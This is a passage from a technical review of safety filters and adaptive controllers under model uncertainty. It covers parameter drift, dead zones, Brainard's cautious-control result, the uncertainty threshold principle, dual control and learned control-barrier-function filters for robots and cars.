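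Over the 150 test runs, 109 of which had a reachable goal, the filter with the separate encoder brought the ball to about 36 more goals than the filter with the world model's encoder, but it also allowed four or five more wall contacts. It is therefore the better filter unless a contact is more than about eight times as bad as an unreached goal. That ratio is very rough because there were so few contacts.

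The exact-state filter had all the information it needed, yet it refused 26% of safe actions, which is closer to the rate with the world model's encoder than to the rate with the separate encoder. So part of the difference in refusals must come from how well each classifier learned, not from merged states. A cleaner comparison is between the exact-state filter and one with the same kind of classifier that reads only the ball's position and speed. That filter had no information about the block and refused 56% of safe actions, more than twice as many.

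The encoders differ more clearly in the planner runs than in refusal rates. The exact-state filter and the world model's filter refused similar shares of randomly chosen actions, but the planner reached 74% of goals with the exact-state filter and 39% with the world model's. Where the refusals occur probably matters. A filter that cannot locate the block may refuse to let the ball through a passage where a block could be, so the ball never gets past, while refusals scattered along the way only slow it down.

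These results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the two world-model encoders only once each, so another training run might give different figures. In the planner runs, they also paired the separate encoder with a different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap at the other cell sizes they tried. With half as many groups of latent states, the overlap was 0.97 to 1.00 for the world model's encoder and 0.52 to 0.54 for the separate one. With twice as many, it was 0.84 to 0.86 for the world model's encoder and 0.37 for the separate one.

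### Errors with the wrong cause

The filters in the maze have fixed settings after training, but an adaptive controller keeps adjusting its settings while it runs so that the machine responds as the designers intended. The adjustment rule treats any gap between the intended and actual response as the result of wrong settings. If the gap has another cause, the controller still changes its settings, and may keep changing them for as long as the gap remains.

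Sanei and French, in *A Comparison Between Two Robust Adaptive Controllers w.r.t a Non–singular Transient Cost*, study a system simple enough to follow by hand. In its simplest form, a machine has one quantity, x, that the controller should hold at zero. The quantity changes at the rate θx + u + d, where u is the controller's command, d is a disturbance and θ is a constant that the controller does not have. The controller uses an estimate of θ, written θ̂, and applies

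u = −ax − θ̂x, with θ̂ increasing at the rate x².

Here a is a positive constant. Without a disturbance, the method works. The estimate rises until the command is strong enough to bring x to zero, then stops changing.

Now add a small constant disturbance. It keeps pushing x away from zero, and since x² is never negative, the estimate can only rise. Let g = a + θ̂ − θ be the overall strength of the correction, or gain. Once x is changing slowly, it is approximately d/g, so the gain grows at the rate d²/g². Solving this gives

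g³ ≈ g₀³ + 3d²t,

where g₀ is the gain at the start and t is the time. The gain never stops growing. With d = 1 and a starting gain of 1, it reaches 10 after about five and a half minutes. With d = 0.1 it takes about nine hours, since a disturbance one-tenth the size makes the drift 100 times slower.

In this idealised machine, a high gain does no harm, and x keeps approaching zero. The danger comes from parts of the machine that the model omits. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested an adaptive controller designed for a simple machine on a slightly more complicated one. The designers' model responds to a command with a lag of one second. The simulated machine has an additional fast component that adds roughly 0.13 seconds of delay.

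In the designers' model, the machine is stable however high the feedback gain. In the simulated one it isn't. If K is the gain, held fixed, the equations that Rohrs and colleagues give lead to the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K,

and a standard test shows that the system is stable only while 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K, or K is below about 17. Above that, each correction arrives too late and makes the next error larger. The controller started with a gain of 0.65, so it had a wide margin, but the adjustment rule had no upper limit.

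The drift then used up the margin. The rule changes the gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the measured output. A disturbance in the measurement appears in both, so their product has a nonzero average and the gain moves steadily in one direction. In two simulations, one with a sine-wave disturbance and one with a constant offset, the output seemed to settle while the gain kept drifting until the system became unstable. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the instability. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, the same relation as in the one-variable example.

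The system became unstable faster at about 2.6 cycles per second, the frequency at which the machine's response is exactly half a cycle late. A correction at that frequency adds to the error it is meant to cancel. The instability began while the controller's settings were still well within the range that would have been stable if held fixed, so a limit on the gain alone would not have prevented it.

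In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gives a different explanation. The controller adjusts two settings, but a constant target gives it only enough information to determine one. Many pairs of settings fit the data equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller through these pairs until it reaches one that makes the machine unstable. Åström offers the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and recommends either varying the target enough, at low frequencies, to determine both settings, or switching the adaptation off when the data are poor.

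Rohrs and colleagues accept that varying the target can help, but warn that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. The two explanations are compatible, because the controller cannot represent a disturbance as a cause of error, and a constant target gives it no data that would contradict the causes it can represent.

### Leaving small errors unexplained

Narendra and Peterson (1981), in *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*, had already proposed a remedy for drift caused by disturbances. The controller stops adjusting its settings when the error is in a dead zone, a range small enough for a disturbance to account for it. If v₀ is the largest error that the disturbance could cause with the right settings, the controller adapts only when the error is larger than v₀ plus a small margin. The dead zone works like "something else" on the monitor's list, because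 it lets the controller leave an error unexplained.

Sanei and French set the edge of the dead zone at D/a, where D is the largest possible disturbance. In the one-variable example, a constant disturbance of that size makes x settle at about D/g, which comes inside the dead zone once g reaches a. At that point θ̂ equals θ, so adaptation stops at about the moment the estimate is right. Without the dead zone, adaptation would have continued past that point indefinitely.

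Narendra and Peterson simulated a machine that is unstable without control, with a disturbance in its measured output. When the controller had no dead zone and a constant target of zero, the output error shrank towards zero while the controller's settings drifted without limit. An operator who checked only the machine's performance would have missed the drift. With a dead zone, the settings reached constant values in a finite time. They also stayed bounded without a dead zone when the target varied enough, which supports Åström's explanation.

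The remedy requires designers to find a bound on the disturbance. For the simulated machine, v₀ was 4.87. A dead zone of 5 kept the settings bounded, but so did a dead zone of 2, which gave a smaller output error even though the proof does not cover it. Narendra and Peterson say that the calculated zones tend to be too conservative. If a dead zone is too large, the controller will ignore a real change in the machine whenever the resulting error stays inside the zone. The error may not go to zero even if the disturbance disappears. *Bounded error adaptive control* (Peterson and Narendra, 1982) presents the method and discusses its limitations.

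The main alternative is projection, which keeps the estimate between fixed limits. It needs a bound on θ instead of one on the disturbance, and the error does go to zero when there is no disturbance. With a disturbance, the estimate can drift to the limit. Sanei and French compare the two methods by adding up the largest values of x, the command and the command's rate of change in the worst case. They prove that the dead zone does better whenever the limit on the estimate is loose enough. Designers who know little about θ will set a loose limit, which lets the gain become very high.

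A later paper by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, uses a form of projection to keep linear machines stable despite unmodelled dynamics when their full state can be measured. This covers the kind of omission Rohrs and colleagues studied, but only under those conditions. Rohrs and colleagues advised using the adaptive methods of their day only where something else could guarantee stability, possibly a switch to a backup controller already known to be stable.

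### When the same gap makes a controller too lenient

A missing explanation does not always lead to caution. In the two-item example, the monitor chose "obstacle" because obstacles produce a wider range of readings than clear roads do, and any sufficiently extreme reading is attributed to the explanation with the wider range. Suppose that readings from both follow bell curves centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for clear roads and 3 for obstacles. An obstacle is then about 22,000 times more likely than a clear road to produce a reading of 5, and even with prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "clear", the monitor reports more than a 99% chance of an obstacle. If the standard deviations are swapped, the monitor reports with near certainty that the road is clear. In both cases the reading may have come from something that neither curve describes.

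Learned world models can make the second mistake. In the slippery-zone test by Cao and Bansal, two of the filters that let the car crash had a mechanism that should have made them more cautious. The disagreement score for UNISafe's networks was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it. The filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adjusts its threshold when its safety estimate differs from a second estimate. But both estimates came from the same faulty world model, so they matched, and the filter registered no error for several steps after the car entered the zone.

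In a test on a real robot, one filter responded well to one unmodelled condition and badly to another. The robot had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws that had missed. In some replays, the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly. UNISafe registered the jerk as unfamiliar and prevented many of the failures. In others, the filter received camera images that were two-thirds of a second old. Cao and Bansal's own filter still prevented a significant number of failures, but the best of the existing filters prevented only half as many. Cao and Bansal suspect that old images look just like the training data, so nothing seemed unfamiliar even though the world model's predictions were wrong.

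In the maze, a single filter made both errors. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. Because the filter with the world model's encoder lacked information about the block, it treated both scenes the same way in every pair. It refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs, making one false intervention in each pair, and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, missing one hazard in each. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

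The balance between missed hazards and refused safe actions depends on the threshold. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, the filter using the world model's encoder and the one using a separate encoder each refused about 4% of safe actions, so the poorer representation caused no extra refusals. At 2%, the first filter refused 30% and the second 16%, and at 0.2% they refused 67% and 28%. A strict limit on misses forces a filter to refuse situations it cannot distinguish from hazards, while a loose limit lets it accept many of them, including some that are hazardous.

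Some of those refusals are justified. In the three-cell example, the second cell has one hazard among 31 actions, so an action from it has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal and the fallback is safe, the filter should refuse the whole cell, even though 30 of the 31 refusals will be false interventions. If a hazard is only ten times as bad, refusing the cell does about three times as much harm as it prevents. A filter with a fixed limit on misses makes the same decision in both cases, because the limit doesn't depend on how bad a refusal is.

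## How uncertainty should change the size of an intervention

The cost inequality used so far determines whether a controller should intervene at all. Many interventions also vary in size. A car can brake gently or fully, and steer back by a few centimetres or by a metre. When the model may be wrong, a small intervention may be better because the action may not work as predicted, or a large one may be better because the danger may be worse than predicted. Which is better depends on what the controller is uncertain about and which mistakes do harm.

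### Holding back when the action may misfire

The classic argument for restraint comes from economics. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) examines policymakers who cannot be sure how strongly their policies will work. The same reasoning applies to a lane-keeping system in a car that has drifted 10 centimetres from the centre of its lane.

Let x be the drift, u the steering action and b the distance that one unit of action moves the car, so that the error afterwards is bu + x. The controller has no exact value for b, only a mean β and a variance σ². If the designers measure loss by the squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, the expected loss is

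E[(bu + x)²] = (βu + x)² + σ²u².

The term (βu + x)² is the square of the average remaining error, and σ²u² is the scatter that the action itself adds. The full correction, u = −x/β, brings the average error to zero. But close to that point a slightly weaker action leaves hardly any more average error and adds noticeably less scatter, so the best action always stops short. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

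u = −βx/(β² + σ²).

Let k = σ/β, the uncertainty about the effect relative to its mean. The best action is then 1/(1 + k²) of the full correction. The table gives the expected loss as a multiple of the loss from doing nothing.

| k | Best share of the full correction | Loss with the best share | Loss with the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
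| 2 | 20% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. Suppose one unit of steering moves the car either 0 or 2 centimetres with equal probability, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. A full correction of the 10-centimetre drift leaves the car 10 centimetres off on one side or the other, which is no better than doing nothing. Half the correction leaves it either 10 centimetres off or in the centre.

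Restraint matters little when the effect of an intervention is fairly predictable. At k = 0.5, a controller that ignores the uncertainty has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for one that accounts for it. At k = 2, ignoring the uncertainty leads to four times the loss of switching the controller off.

### Uncertainty about the disturbance

Suppose instead that the controller knows exactly how the steering works but is unsure how far the car has drifted. If the drift has a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3, the uncertainty adds 9 to the expected squared error whatever the controller does, so the best action is the same as for a drift of exactly 10. Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* makes this point about Brainard's model and adds that people sometimes misleadingly cite Brainard's result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty. Economists call this property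 certainty equivalence. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* explains that the best policy in such models does not depend on the variance of the noise.

The mean should account for both the sensor's error and the usual size of drifts. If drifts and sensor errors are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, a reading of 10 centimetres implies an average drift of 5. A controller that corrects for the full 10 overreacts because it treats the reading as the mean drift.

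An unfamiliar-input alarm does not show which kind of uncertainty has increased. A strange object beside the road may make it uncertain whether there is anything to avoid, while a strange road surface makes the effect of steering uncertain. By Brainard's calculation, only uncertainty about the effect of steering is a reason for a smaller correction. If a monitor gives both images the same score, the controller cannot use that score to decide whether to reduce its correction.

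The same condition often affects both the drift and the effect of steering. Suppose a car has drifted 15 centimetres on a slippery patch, where each unit of steering moves it 0.5 centimetres. On a normal patch, it has drifted 5 centimetres and each unit moves it 1.5. If both cases are equally likely, the average drift is 10 centimetres and k is 0.5, but the best share falls from 80% to 60% because the steering is weakest where the drift is largest. If the steering were strongest where the drift is largest, the best share would be 100%. A designer who estimates the two uncertainties separately will miss this relationship.

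### The limit of restraint

Brainard's calculation covers a single action against an error that stays put. Many errors grow if the controller leaves them, like the lean of a bicycle. Suppose that whatever remains after each action grows by a factor a before the next one, and that the effect of the action varies independently from step to step. The best response leaves a share k²/(1 + k²) of the mean squared error, and the growth multiplies this by a². Each step therefore multiplies the mean squared error by

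a²k²/(1 + k²).

With a = 1.5 and k = 1, the multiplier is 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125, so the error grows by this measure whatever the controller does. A stronger action would add too much scatter, and a weaker one would leave too much of the original error.

Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, used a simple example of this kind to show that no optimal long-run policy exists once the uncertainty passes a threshold. In the present example, the threshold is the value of k at which the multiplier equals 1. It falls as errors grow faster, so a controller has to predict the effect of its own actions better when a situation deteriorates quickly. The threshold is about 2.2 if errors grow by 10% per step, 0.89 if they grow by 50%, and 0.58 if they double.

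Unpredictable growth lowers the limit further. *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) analyses a model in which the growth factor also varies at random. If it varies independently of the action's effect, its variance is added to the multiplier. With average growth of 1.5 and k = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.45, well below 1, but a standard deviation of 0.8 in the growth factor raises it to 1.09.

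Ku and colleagues also found that a control rule can be optimal for discounted future losses and still leave the system unstable. If each step's loss counts α times as much as the previous step's, an optimal rule exists as long as the multiplier is below 1/α. With α = 0.8, that limit is 1.25, so an optimal rule exists for a multiplier of 1.125, but the system's mean squared error can still grow without end under that rule. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend checking stability separately.

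Above the threshold, acting is still far better than doing nothing. After ten steps with a multiplier of 1.125, the mean squared error is about three times its starting value, compared with more than 3,000 times without control. But adjusting the size of the action can't bring the error down. The easiest way to do that is often to reduce the growth per step. If slowing the car cuts this growth from 1.5 to 1.4, the multiplier falls to 0.98.

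How alarming the threshold is depends on how stability is measured. Suppose the steering still moves the car either 0 or 2 centimetres per unit, but the value is now drawn afresh at each step. Applying half the correction then either removes the error completely or leaves it to grow. After ten steps, the error has gone in all but one run in 1,024, but in that run it is 58 times its original size, which accounts for all the growth in the mean squared error. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, work out the limit for a range of stability measures and show that an error can be unstable in mean square and yet stay within fixed bounds with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

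Neither measure is obviously right for a safety controller. The controller is there to prevent the rare runaway, and one run in 1,024 adds up to many accidents across a large fleet. But the mean square treats an error of 58 units as 100 times as bad as one of 5.8, even if either would take the car off the road. The designer is usually better off calculating the probability that the car will leave the lane.

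Ranade and Sahai also give the limit on how much error growth a controller can be certain to contain. If the effect of one unit of control action always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the controller can contain errors that would otherwise grow by up to a factor of two at each step. If the range includes zero, the controller cannot be certain to contain any growth, because every action might do nothing.

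### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Squared error penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, but for a braking car, stopping five metres late means a collision, while stopping five metres early is only a nuisance. Suppose the brakes deliver either half or one and a half times the deceleration that the controller requests. To be sure of stopping in time, the controller has to request twice the deceleration it would need with normal brakes. Brainard's rule, with k = 0.5, would have it request only 80% of that normal deceleration, and with the weak brakes the car would need two and a half times the available distance to stop.

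Uncertainty about how long a disturbance will last can also favour a stronger response, even with squared error. Barlevy gives a simplified version of an argument that the economist Thomas Sargent made in 1999. In terms of the car, a crosswind pushes it sideways, and the controller has to choose its steering for the next second from the wind in the last one. A fraction ρ of the wind carries over from each second to the next, and fresh gusts are added at random. The controller corrects for a fixed fraction c of the last reading. The avoidable part of its average squared error is then proportional to

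(ρ − c)²/(1 − ρ²).

If the designers know ρ, they should set c equal to it. Suppose instead that ρ may be 0.5 or 0.9. If the controller corrects for 70% of the wind, the midpoint, c is off by 0.2 in either case. But a persistent wind builds up, so the same mistake about ρ leads to larger errors when ρ is 0.9. The divisor 1 − ρ² in the loss accounts for this. Minimising the larger of the two possible losses therefore gives c = 0.77, a stronger correction than the midpoint. If the two values are equally likely, minimising the expected loss gives c = 0.82.

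The stronger response comes from two assumptions about the problem, not from pessimism. The first is that the controller's steering works exactly as predicted, so acting adds no scatter. The second is that the controller cannot learn ρ and change its rule as it runs.

Worst-case design is the other well-known source of arguments for strong action. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, look for decision rules that work well across a set of models surrounding the one the designer believes to be approximately right. One way to do this is to imagine an opponent who adds a disturbance w to cause the greatest possible loss and pays a penalty for straying from the designer's model. In a one-step example where the action has a predictable effect and a cost of u², the controller chooses u to minimise the largest value, over all w, of

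(x + u + w)² + u² − θw².

The number θ must be above 1, and a smaller θ lets the opponent use larger disturbances. The most damaging disturbance is w = (x + u)/(θ − 1), which pushes in the same direction as the error x + u that remains after the controller acts. Because the disturbance amplifies this remaining error, the best action is to cancel a share θ/(2θ − 1) of x. Without an opponent (θ infinitely large), the controller cancels only half the error because the objective also penalizes action. It cancels two-thirds when θ = 2 and five-sixths when θ = 1.25.

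The designer still has to choose θ. Hansen and Sargent suggest using detection error probabilities, which measure how easily one could distinguish the distorted model from the original using the available data. The designer doesn't need to guard against a distortion that the data would already have exposed.

In larger models the answer varies. Onatski and Stock, in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that policies designed for the worst case in a two-equation model of the US economy were usually, but not always, more aggressive. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that rules were more aggressive than the ordinary optimum when they guarded against uncertainty that could not be specified, and less aggressive when they guarded against misspecified dynamics.

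Barlevy applies worst-case design to Brainard's problem and finds that it is not inherently aggressive. If the action's effect lies in a known range of positive values, the controller acts as if the effect equals the midpoint. For a range from 0.5 to 1.5, the midpoint is 1, so the controller applies the full correction. If the expected effect is 1 but the range runs from 0.4 to 1.2, it applies 125% of the full correction, because the action could prove much weaker than expected but only slightly stronger. If the range includes negative values, so that the action might make things worse, the controller does nothing.

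The worst-case rule switches abruptly between these answers. When the effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.99, the rule applies the full correction, because the worst possible loss from correcting is 0.98, compared with 1 for doing nothing. If the range widens to −0.01 to 2.01, the worst possible loss from the full correction rises to 1.02 and the controller stops acting. Yet if every value in that range is equally likely, doing nothing has about three times the expected loss of the full correction. Barlevy remarks that the approach has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in such cases. This is a serious weakness when the condition is unknown, because designers rarely have grounds for setting the lower end of the range at 0.01 rather than −0.01.

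When a controller has two aims, it may not be clear which response is stronger. Barlevy illustrates this with a simplified model by the economist Marc Giannoni, which can be restated for a car that is following another too closely. The controller gives equal weight to reducing the shortfall in the gap and avoiding harsh braking. If one unit of braking closes one unit of the shortfall, the controller should close half the shortfall. If a unit of braking might close as little as half a unit, the worst-case plan is to close only 20%, because closing more could require very harsh braking. This plan accepts a larger remaining shortfall to limit how harsh the braking could be.

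Barlevy attributes the whole pattern to an asymmetry in the risks. In Brainard's problem, acting exposes the policymaker to a risk that doing nothing avoids. When a disturbance may persist, responding too little is the larger risk. A designer therefore has to work out whether responding too much or too little is riskier before deciding whether uncertainty is a reason for caution and what caution would be.

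### Acting in order to learn

The growth limit applies when the effect of an action changes unpredictably at every step, so past effects don't help predict the next one. Information about the next effect would raise the limit. In one of Ranade and Sahai's examples, the average effect is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so the controller can hardly tell whether an action will help or hurt. If it learns in advance which half of the range the next effect will fall in, it can withstand slightly more than twice as much growth, under their weakest definition of stability.

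A controller can often learn about an unknown condition by acting. The grip of an unfamiliar road is unknown, but it may stay much the same for the next hundred metres, so the result of one action can help predict the result of the next. In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, in which the controller chooses an action by considering both how it will change the system and what information it will provide.

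Suppose a robot is 10 centimetres off its line after a repair that may have reversed its steering. There is a 50% chance that each unit of action moves it 1 centimetre towards the line and a 50% chance that each unit moves it 1 centimetre away. The average effect is zero, so Brainard's rule is to do nothing. Now suppose the robot can act twice and measures its position in between, with a standard error of 1 centimetre. After the first action, the controller assumes the steering direction that is more likely given the reading and makes a full correction. If the first action was zero, the reading contains no information about the steering, and the best second action is also zero.

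| Size of first action | Expected squared error after first action | After second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 cm | 101 | 63 | 164 |
| 3 cm | 109 | 1 | 110 |
| 10 cm | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A 3-centimetre probe works much better than either the full correction or no action. It slightly increases the expected error at first but almost always reveals which way the steering works. A 1-centimetre probe is too small for the sensor to measure reliably, so in 16% of runs the reading indicates the wrong direction and the robot ends up 20 centimetres off.

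*Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture notes from DTU Compute, calls this conflict the fundamental paradox of adaptive control, because good control requires small signals and good estimation requires large ones. The notes also show that at the last step of a task, the optimal dual controller is identical to the cautious one, which follows Brainard's kind of rule. Information has no value at that step because no further action can use it.

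A controller that applies the cautious rule at every step can get stuck. When it is very uncertain, it acts weakly, so it gains little evidence and remains uncertain. The robot that follows this rule in the example will stay 10 centimetres off its line forever, although it could learn how to get back by making one small movement.

Calculating the best probe is hard outside small examples, because the controller has to plan a response to every reading that each possible action might produce. Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002) calls the optimal solution computationally intractable and reviews approximations. Many start from a cautious controller and add some probing, for instance through an extra term in the loss function.

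A probe also has to be strong enough to separate the possibilities that matter. If a car is travelling at 72 km/h on a road whose friction coefficient may be 1.05 or 0.6, a light tap on the brakes would not distinguish the two, because the car responds differently only under hard braking. Half a second of braking hard enough to need a coefficient of 0.7 would slow the car by about 3.4 metres per second on the good surface, but by only about 2.9 on the slippery one, where the tyres don't have enough grip.

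The test takes about nine metres of road. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the car can run the test and still stop easily on either surface. If the obstacle is only 25 metres away, the car doesn't have room for the test and should brake fully whichever surface it is on.

Probing works when the controller can undo the action, the condition lasts long enough for the result to be useful, and the model can represent the result. Many unknown conditions don't meet the last requirement. Creeping forward at the junction might make the police officer wave more vigorously, but a filter without a variable for gestures could not use that information.

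### What "proportional" has to include

Proportional intervention, in the sense used here, depends on the likely harm, the uncertainty and the cost of intervening. All three fit into Brainard's calculation. Let H be the weight on the squared error and ru² the cost of an action of size u. The best share of the full correction becomes

1/(1 + k² + r/(Hβ²)).

With k = 1 and r = β², the share is 33% when H is 1, 48% when H is 10 and just under 50% when H is 1,000. Raising H makes the penalty for acting negligible, but uncertainty about the effect still halves the response. Under the yes-or-no rule, by contrast, a large enough H justifies any intervention that lowers the probability of harm, however slightly. Designers who conclude that a grave danger also justifies a forceful response will make an action too strong when its effect is unpredictable.

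The formula holds only for a single action and for errors that are equally bad in both directions. Even a well-calibrated danger score is therefore not enough to set the size of an intervention. The controller also needs to estimate how reliably its action works under the conditions that triggered the alarm, how fast the situation is getting worse, which direction of error does more harm, and whether there is time to act again after seeing the result. These can differ between two actions at the same moment. On an unfamiliar surface, a car that has drifted from the centre of its lane should steer back gently, because too much steering is as bad as too little, and the first movement will show how the tyres respond. If there is also an obstacle 25 metres ahead, the car should brake as hard as it can.

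## Safety filters that adjust their caution while running

Designers set the level of caution in advance for most of the filters described so far. The same setting applies on dry and wet roads, so it will be stricter than necessary on dry roads or too lax on wet ones. Some recent filters change the setting from moment to moment, using a signal such as confidence in the driving software or the size of the filter's recent mistakes. This helps only if the signal changes when the danger does, and early enough for the filter to respond.

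### How fast a margin may shrink

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a function h that measures the safety margin and is negative in every unsafe state. At each step, the filter allows only actions that its model predicts will satisfy

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γh(now),

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The margin may lose at most a fraction γ of its value per step. If h is 10 metres, it may shrink by 0.8 metres at γ = 0.08 and by 5.5 metres at γ = 0.55. After ten steps at the fastest permitted rate, 4.3 metres would remain in the first case and about 3 millimetres in the second.

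Rearranging the condition gives h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), so a margin that is nonnegative now stays nonnegative at the next step. If the model is right, every value of γ keeps the machine safe and a small one only makes it slower, so the choice affects safety only when the model is wrong.

For the car approaching an obstacle at 72 km/h, let h be the distance that would remain after full braking with the assumed friction coefficient of 1.05. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second, the driving software never brakes on its own, and the filter brakes only as hard as the condition requires. The car covers 2 metres between checks, which the condition allows as long as h is at least 2/γ metres. The filter therefore starts to slow the car about 44 metres from the obstacle when γ = 0.08 and about 23 metres from it when γ = 0.55.

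On the dry road, the car stops in time with either setting. On the wet road, the car needs 34 metres to stop, and with the permissive filter it hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The cautious filter begins with ten metres to spare but uses them up by braking gently at first, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. A small γ makes the modelling error much less harmful in this example, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

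### Confidence in the driving software

Borquez and Fisac vary γ according to how familiar the situation is to the driving software. They tested this on a simulated racing car driven by a neural network that turns laser scans of the track into steering and speed. The network had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. They judge familiarity by how well a second network reconstructs each scan, the same sign of novelty that Maguire and colleagues used. A good reconstruction raises γ towards 0.55 and a bad one lowers it towards 0.08.

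The filter's margin h is the clearance the car would keep from the edge of the track during the best of three emergency stops, with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps per method on three harder tracks with sharper corners, including right-hand ones. They did this first with the grip the filter assumes, then on a slippery surface without changing the filter's model.

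| Filter | Crashes, assumed grip | Lap time | Crashes, slippery track | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| γ set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

On the slippery track, the permissive filter also ran out of time on two laps. The cautious and modulated filters both completed all 60 laps, and the modulated filter was 0.5 seconds a lap faster. That is a small gain over leaving γ at 0.08, and even with normal grip the difference was only 1.2 seconds, or about 4%. If the laps were independent, 60 without a crash would still be compatible with a crash rate of nearly 5%. The rate could be higher than that, because laps by one driver on three tracks are not independent. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

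The confidence score could not reflect friction, because a laser scan measures the track's shape, not its grip. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because the driving network had not trained on such corners. Low grip also made the filter's predictions wrong there, so the score fell in the right places, but for a reason unrelated to grip. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the general problem of model error, which can make the computed emergency manoeuvre differ from the real one and so invalidate the guarantee.

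Borquez and Fisac state that their method works only if, outside the operational design domain, confidence is low wherever the filter's monitor is invalid. Confidence can be low there because those states are unfamiliar to the driving software, or because the model error itself pushes the machine into unfamiliar states.

A simple example breaks the condition. If the driving network also trained on sharp corners on dry asphalt until it took them fast and their scans looked familiar, and the track then became wet, the scans would hardly change. Confidence would stay high and γ would stay near 0.55, so the modulated filter would behave like the permissive one that crashed. The same would happen to the car approaching an obstacle if the obstacle were a depot gate where the software had stopped a thousand times in dry weather. Full confidence would set γ to 0.55, and the car would hit the gate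 at about 45 km/h, compared with 10 km/h for a filter fixed at 0.08. Training the driving network better can therefore make this filter less safe on a wet surface. Unfamiliar scans may lower γ once the car is sliding, but that is too late to prevent the slide.

A confidence score describes the whole situation, so it is the same whether the driver proposes to brake or to accelerate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, instead estimate the near-term risk of each possible action. One of their applications is insulin dosing, where two doses can carry very different risks at the same glucose reading. Their controller has several estimates of each action's value. It scores the action with a weighted average of the lowest and highest estimates, where the lowest has a weight equal to the predicted risk and the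 highest has the remaining weight. If the estimates run from 4 to 10, an action with a predicted risk of 0.1 scores 9.4 and one with a risk of 0.8 scores 5.2. The risk predictor learns from recorded violations, so, like other learned predictors, it is less reliable in conditions that the records lack.

### Turning uncertainty into a margin

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) varies an allowance for sensing errors rather than the permitted rate of shrinkage. In the main experiment, a network uses a laser scan to estimate a simulated car's distance and direction to an obstacle, and another component scores how uncertain that estimate is. Beforehand, the researchers find the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score in a set of familiar scans, after removing scans with extreme scores. While the car drives, the filter multiplies this ratio by the current score to get the allowance.

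The network was trained on small round obstacles. Yun and Azizan tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. They placed the goal behind the obstacle and ran each filter 1,000 times. They compared two uncertainty estimates. Deep Ensemble measures disagreement among five networks. SCOD uses a single network and compares its sensitivity to a new input with its sensitivity to the training data.

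| Allowance for sensing error | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Based on SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Based on Deep Ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble detected unfamiliar scans better than SCOD. It scored a random unfamiliar scan higher than a random familiar one with probability 0.997, compared with 0.956 for SCOD. Yet the car with the ensemble got stuck in two-thirds of its runs.

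The cause was the size of the scores. According to the published calibration figures, the two methods give similar allowances for distance error on an average familiar scan, about 16 centimetres for SCOD and 18 for the ensemble. On unfamiliar scans, the SCOD score rose to about 2.5 times its usual level, which raises its allowance to about 40 centimetres. The ensemble's score often rose to ten or more times its usual level, and a tenfold rise brings its allowance to about 1.8 metres.

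The filter's margin h is the angle between the car's heading and the edge of the obstacle. With Yun and Azizan's constants, even a stationary car satisfies the condition only if this angle, in radians, is at least the combined allowance for distance and direction. That minimum is about 25 degrees for SCOD and 115 degrees for a tenfold rise in the ensemble's score. A car that has to point 115 degrees away from an obstacle cannot drive past it to a goal on the other side.

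Detecting unfamiliar scans only requires them to score higher than familiar ones. Setting a margin also requires the error to grow in proportion to the score, and the researchers had measured that ratio only on familiar scans. Neither estimate was proportional to the error. The true distance lay within SCOD's allowance at only 21% of time steps and within the ensemble's at 70%. The SCOD version avoided every collision even though its allowance was usually too small, which is a reason to doubt that it would do so with other obstacles.

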